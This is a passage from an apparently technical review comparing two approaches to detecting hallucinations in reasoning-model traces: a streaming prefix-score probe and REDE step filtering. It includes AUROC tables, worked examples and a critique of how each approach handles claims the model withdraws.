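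A probe can also be trained to judge each *answer* a model considers as it reasons. Zhang and colleagues study this kind of self-checking in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), which Lu, Pan and colleagues cite as support for the view that the internal state keeps changing as the model reasons. Suppose a model first says that Parliament spent 24 years in Melbourne and then changes its answer to 26. A good probe of this kind would give a high risk score at 24 and a low one at 26. This would help decide when the model should stop, but it wouldn't cover a claim like the one about Sydney, which the model drops before giving any answer.

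### From sentences to a running score

Reasoning can stay clean after a wrong sentence or stay corrupted after a right one. Lu, Pan and colleagues therefore train a second probe to predict their prefix labels, which mark the reasoning so far as clean or corrupted. At each sentence, this probe takes the hidden-state representation and the step probe's score, and returns a score for all the reasoning up to that point.

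Its training has two parts. The main part penalizes disagreement with the prefix labels and gives extra weight to the last one, which always matches whether the final answer was marked right. The other part links the two probes. With s as the step score and p as the prefix score, it adds the penalty

max(0, s − p)² × s²

for each sentence. If the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.3, the penalty is 0.6² × 0.9², or about 0.29. If the step score is 0.1 and the prefix score is 0.8, there is no penalty. This part of the training therefore pushes the prefix score up when a sentence looks wrong, but never pulls it down when a sentence looks right. Only the labels do that.

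The table gives the AUROC of the prefix score over all sentences and then at the last sentence, where the score is used to judge the answer. The last three rows are other methods trained on the same labels.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix score, all sentences | 87.30% | 88.02% | 87.98% |
| Prefix score, last sentence | 72.69% | 81.05% | 92.18% |
| Average of all tokens, last sentence | 61.14% | 78.70% | 91.34% |
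| LLM-Check, last sentence | 56.85% | 65.10% | 66.10% |
| ICR Probe, last sentence | 57.40% | 55.89% | 85.58% |

The 92% for the DeepSeek distill is a strong result for robustness to revision, because its traces include withdrawn claims and the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones. The new design contributes little to it, since averaging all the tokens gives nearly the same figure. The comparison also doesn't show whether the detector uses revision as evidence. For example, none of the other methods uses trace length, so we can't tell how much information the hidden states add beyond length.

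Lu, Pan and colleagues say in their introduction that the approach correctly identifies 78% of traces. That matches the final accuracy on Llama, where about 73% of the answers were wrong, so flagging every trace would be almost as accurate. On the DeepSeek distill, accuracy was 87.52%, compared with about 52% for always giving the more common verdict.

LLM-Check measures how widely the hidden representations spread, much like the hidden-state method that did no better than guessing in the RFC audit. Lu, Pan and colleagues describe a wide spread as the sign of hallucination, whereas the audit treated a narrow spread as the sign. A probe trained on labels can learn which direction indicates hallucination, but a fixed rule that assumes the wrong direction would rank cases backwards.

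### What happens after the model recovers

AUROC treats sentences separately, so it can't show how quickly the detector reacts when the model goes wrong or recovers. Lu, Pan and colleagues devised eight measures for this. Four deal with recovery:

- how far the score drops at the sentence where the label returns to clean
- how many more sentences the score stays above 0.5
- whether it falls below 0.5 within three sentences
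- how low it is, on average, over the clean sentences that follow the first error.

They chart the results for Llama and Qwen, and report that their method did well on all eight measures while the average of all tokens did much worse. The chart doesn't cover the DeepSeek distill, the model for which recovery is most relevant.

We can apply the measures to one of their examples, the trace in which a model correctly gives Descartes's dates after a confused digression about his birthplace. The table shows the prefix score at some of its sentences.

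| Sentence | What the model is doing | Label | Prefix score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Identifying Descartes | Clean | 0.22 |
| 15 | Starting the detour | Corrupted | 0.46 |
| 16 | Inventing details about his birthplace | Corrupted | 0.77 |
| 21 | Settling on France | Corrupted | 0.88 |
| 22 | Returning to his dates | Clean | 0.87 |
| 25 | Working out the period | Clean | 0.81 |
| 29 | Finishing the reasoning | Clean | 0.71 |

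The detector's score rises quickly, passing 0.5 one sentence after the detour starts, but falls slowly once the model recovers. It drops by only 0.01 when the model returns to the dates and stays above 0.5 for all eight remaining sentences, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag a correct answer. Lu, Pan and colleagues reasonably cite the falling score as a sign that the detector registers the recovery, but the score falls too slowly to prevent the false alarm. However, the model never withdraws the place it invented, so a somewhat raised score is reasonable.

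The example about five golfers, which has a faulty answer key, also ends with a high score, 0.85. This is understandable because the reasoning is so contradictory. The detector's score also jumps from 0.24 to 0.52 when the reasoning model wrongly calls two premises inconsistent, an error that the annotating model missed.

Lu, Pan and colleagues conclude from four plotted traces that hallucination is asymmetric, because the prefix score rises quickly after errors but falls only after several good sentences. But the one-sided penalty used in training could produce the same pattern. If retraining the probe with a two-sided penalty made the score fall much faster after errors, the asymmetry would come from the detector rather than the reasoning.

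The prefix score comes close to tracking claims, since it is supposed to fall when the model corrects itself, but it is a single number for the whole prefix. If a model states two false claims and withdraws one, the score should stay high because the other claim still affects the reasoning, so it can't show which claim the model withdrew. A detector that tracks claims would need a separate score for each claim, updated whenever the model returned to it.

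### Discarding most of the trace

Fang and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They argue that most of a long trace does not help a detector judge the answer, and that the detector works better without it. They labelled 4,355 steps that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME 2024 problems, and classed 27% as informative, 24% as irrelevant and 49% as repetitive.

Their method, REDE, learns to filter out the noise without human labels. Its training signal is the attention that the last token of the final answer gives to each step. In the labelled traces, informative steps received an average attention of 0.0065, repetitive steps 0.0033 and irrelevant steps 0.0021. REDE works as follows:

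1. It adds up the attention on every token in a step, then takes the steps with the most attention as examples of informative steps and those with the least as examples of noise.
2. It represents each step by an average of its tokens' hidden states, weighted by 1 ÷ (the probability the model gave the token). A token with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 20, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets about 1.1.
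3. It trains a small network to transform these representations so that informative steps end up close together, while noisy steps end up far from them and from each other.
4. For a new trace, it measures the distance from each transformed step to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the same trace and drops the steps with the largest distances.

New traces therefore don't need attention scores. On TruthfulQA, results improved steadily as REDE dropped more steps, up to 70% of them, and got worse beyond that.

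A separate detector then evaluates the answer from the remaining steps. The table shows the effect on an ordinary probe, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and on CCS (contrast-consistent search). CCS uses no such labels and searches for a direction in the hidden states that gives logically consistent results for contrasting pairs. The table also includes ARS (answer-agreement representation shaping), a related method that keeps the whole trace. According to Fang and colleagues, ARS makes small changes to the model's internal state at the boundary between trace and answer, and uses them to learn a better representation of the answer. CCS then runs on that representation.

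| Model and questions | CCS, full trace | CCS, after REDE | CCS with ARS, full trace | Trained probe, full trace | Trained probe, after REDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 68.63% | 87.32% | 81.92% | 80.42% | 86.44% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 63.27% | 81.33% | 77.03% | 81.05% | 87.06% |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 61.64% | 82.17% | 80.05% | 82.82% | 87.19% |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-hop | 58.19% | 73.41% | 70.31% | 77.84% | 82.94% |
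| DeepSeek distill, TruthfulQA | 54.14% | 78.30% | 75.42% | 70.02% | 74.37% |
| DeepSeek distill, maths | 63.62% | 74.24% | 72.18% | 77.19% | 83.91% |
| DeepSeek distill, programming | 55.16% | 79.09% | 73.97% | 75.07% | 82.55% |
| DeepSeek distill, multi-hop | 60.77% | 72.85% | 68.40% | 70.05% | 78.71% |

Filtering raised the AUROC of CCS by 18 points on average, but that of the trained probe by only 6. The full trace therefore contained a lot of usable information, since a probe trained with labels could already find most of it. ARS raised the AUROC of CCS by 14 points on average without removing any steps. REDE is still better, but much of the improvement doesn't depend on removing steps.

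The probe's accuracy depends on which steps are kept. When Fang and colleagues removed steps at random on TruthfulQA, the trained probe's AUROC fell from 80.42% to 74.57%. Keeping only the last 30% of the trace gave 77.53%, and keeping only the first 30% gave 68.42%. One of four existing methods for shortening or improving reasoning was a slightly better filter than REDE for the trained probe (87.31% against 86.44%), but REDE did better with the other three detectors they tried.

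Two maths examples show the effect on single traces. In one, Qwen3-8B makes an arithmetic error while finding the radius of the sphere that fits inside a tetrahedron, and gives a wrong answer after 84 steps. The trained probe gives the full trace a risk score of only 0.41. After REDE removes 70% of the steps, the score rises to 0.86. In the other, a correct but long-winded solution gets a score of 0.77, which falls to 0.28 after REDE removes 71% of the steps. The researchers presumably chose these examples to illustrate the method well, so they are weak evidence of how often filtering changes the verdict.

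### Does the noise include revision?

It probably does, but Fang and colleagues don't report how much. Their three labels for reasoning steps don't include one for reflections or withdrawn claims. A step is informative if it adds information that directly supports the final answer, irrelevant if it doesn't help to solve the problem or verify the answer, and repetitive if a later step expresses the same content more completely or decisively.

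In the Canberra trace, steps 3 to 5 would probably all count as irrelevant, because the question doesn't ask where Parliament sat before the move. It would be harder to label a trace in which the model wrote "Parliament moved there in 1913" and later "Wait, no, it was 1927". The correction supports the answer and should count as informative. The false date neither supports the answer nor repeats the true date. An annotator who has to choose one of the three labels might reasonably pick "irrelevant" or "repetitive", and either label would classify the withdrawn claim as noise.

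REDE starts a new step at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", so a doubt usually becomes a separate step from the claim it concerns. REDE then adds up the attention over each step's tokens, so a short doubt may get a low score simply because it is short. The filter could therefore keep a confident false claim and drop the brief retraction that follows it, making it look as if the model had never questioned the claim.

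REDE's classification of steps as informative or noisy agreed with the human labels 86.37% of the time, while calling every step noise would have agreed 73% of the time. This is an improvement, but it doesn't measure how often the filter separates a claim from its retraction. Researchers could measure that by labeling pairs of claims and retractions, then counting how often REDE keeps both, drops both or keeps only one.

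### Do the two approaches conflict?

Both Lu, Pan and colleagues and Fang and colleagues found that averaging over a whole trace hides useful signals. The streaming detector addresses this by reading only the current sentence. Even its judgement of the answer comes from the last sentence, although the hidden states there reflect everything before it. REDE addresses the problem by removing steps. Fang and colleagues also found that later versions of a repeated step were more useful than earlier ones.

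The detectors differ mainly in what they have to predict. Step and prefix labels require a detector to react when an error appears and, ideally, when the model repairs it, whereas Fang and colleagues label only the final answer. For predicting that label, filtering out withdrawn claims is a reasonable way to make a detector robust to revision, because a detector that never processes a claim can't count it against the answer. However, filtering rules out claim tracking, because the filtered trace no longer contains a full record of what the model claimed and withdrew.

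The steps that REDE removes may still carry information, even though filtering improves results. REDE removes the same share of steps from every trace, so it also hides differences in how much of each trace was irrelevant or repetitive. For example, a detector that also used Feng and colleagues' failed-step fraction would have to calculate it before REDE removed the steps.

Fang and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B write new answers to maths problems from the filtered traces. Accuracy fell from 81.43% to 80.00%, a difference of two problems out of 140. The removed steps were evidently unnecessary for reaching the answers, but they could still help someone judge them, just as crossed-out work in an exam may show that the student was guessing.

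Researchers could test whether revision adds information by giving a detector the filtered trace and the full trace's length, then adding a measure of revision from the full trace. If AUROC rose, the revision removed by filtering would be useful evidence. Neither team ran this test, and comparing the published figures can't replace it. The streaming detector reached 92% on the DeepSeek distill, while REDE with a trained probe reached 79% on multi-hop questions with a distill of the same size. But the streaming data also include logic puzzles and leave out traces with implausible labels, which may make the streaming detector's task easier.

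### Other models, judges and question sets

Most of these results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fang and colleagues also tested REDE on two 32-billion-parameter models, where the trained probe scored 90.87% and 78.95% on TruthfulQA. Both scores are higher than those for the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. There is therefore no sign yet that filtering stops working as models grow, although the largest hosted models are much larger than those tested.

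The final-answer labels add further uncertainty. When Fang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with a DeepSeek distill as the judge, the trained probe's AUROC after filtering fell from 87.06% to 78.41% in maths but hardly changed on TruthfulQA. Maths answers should be easy to mark, so a gap of almost nine points suggests that at least one judge makes many mistakes.

After training on multi-hop questions, REDE's filter gave an AUROC of 88.04% on programming problems, compared with 87.19% for a filter trained on programming. This is good evidence that the filter doesn't depend on one subject, but the experiment appears to test only the filter, and not whether a probe trained to detect wrong multi-hop answers can also detect faulty programs.

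One model can filter another model's trace. Fang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B select the steps from a smaller model's trace, then prompted the smaller model to state its certainty in its answer. The AUROC of this stated certainty was 3 to 8 points higher than with the full trace. The method therefore doesn't need the smaller model's hidden states, but it does need the raw trace rather than a summary.
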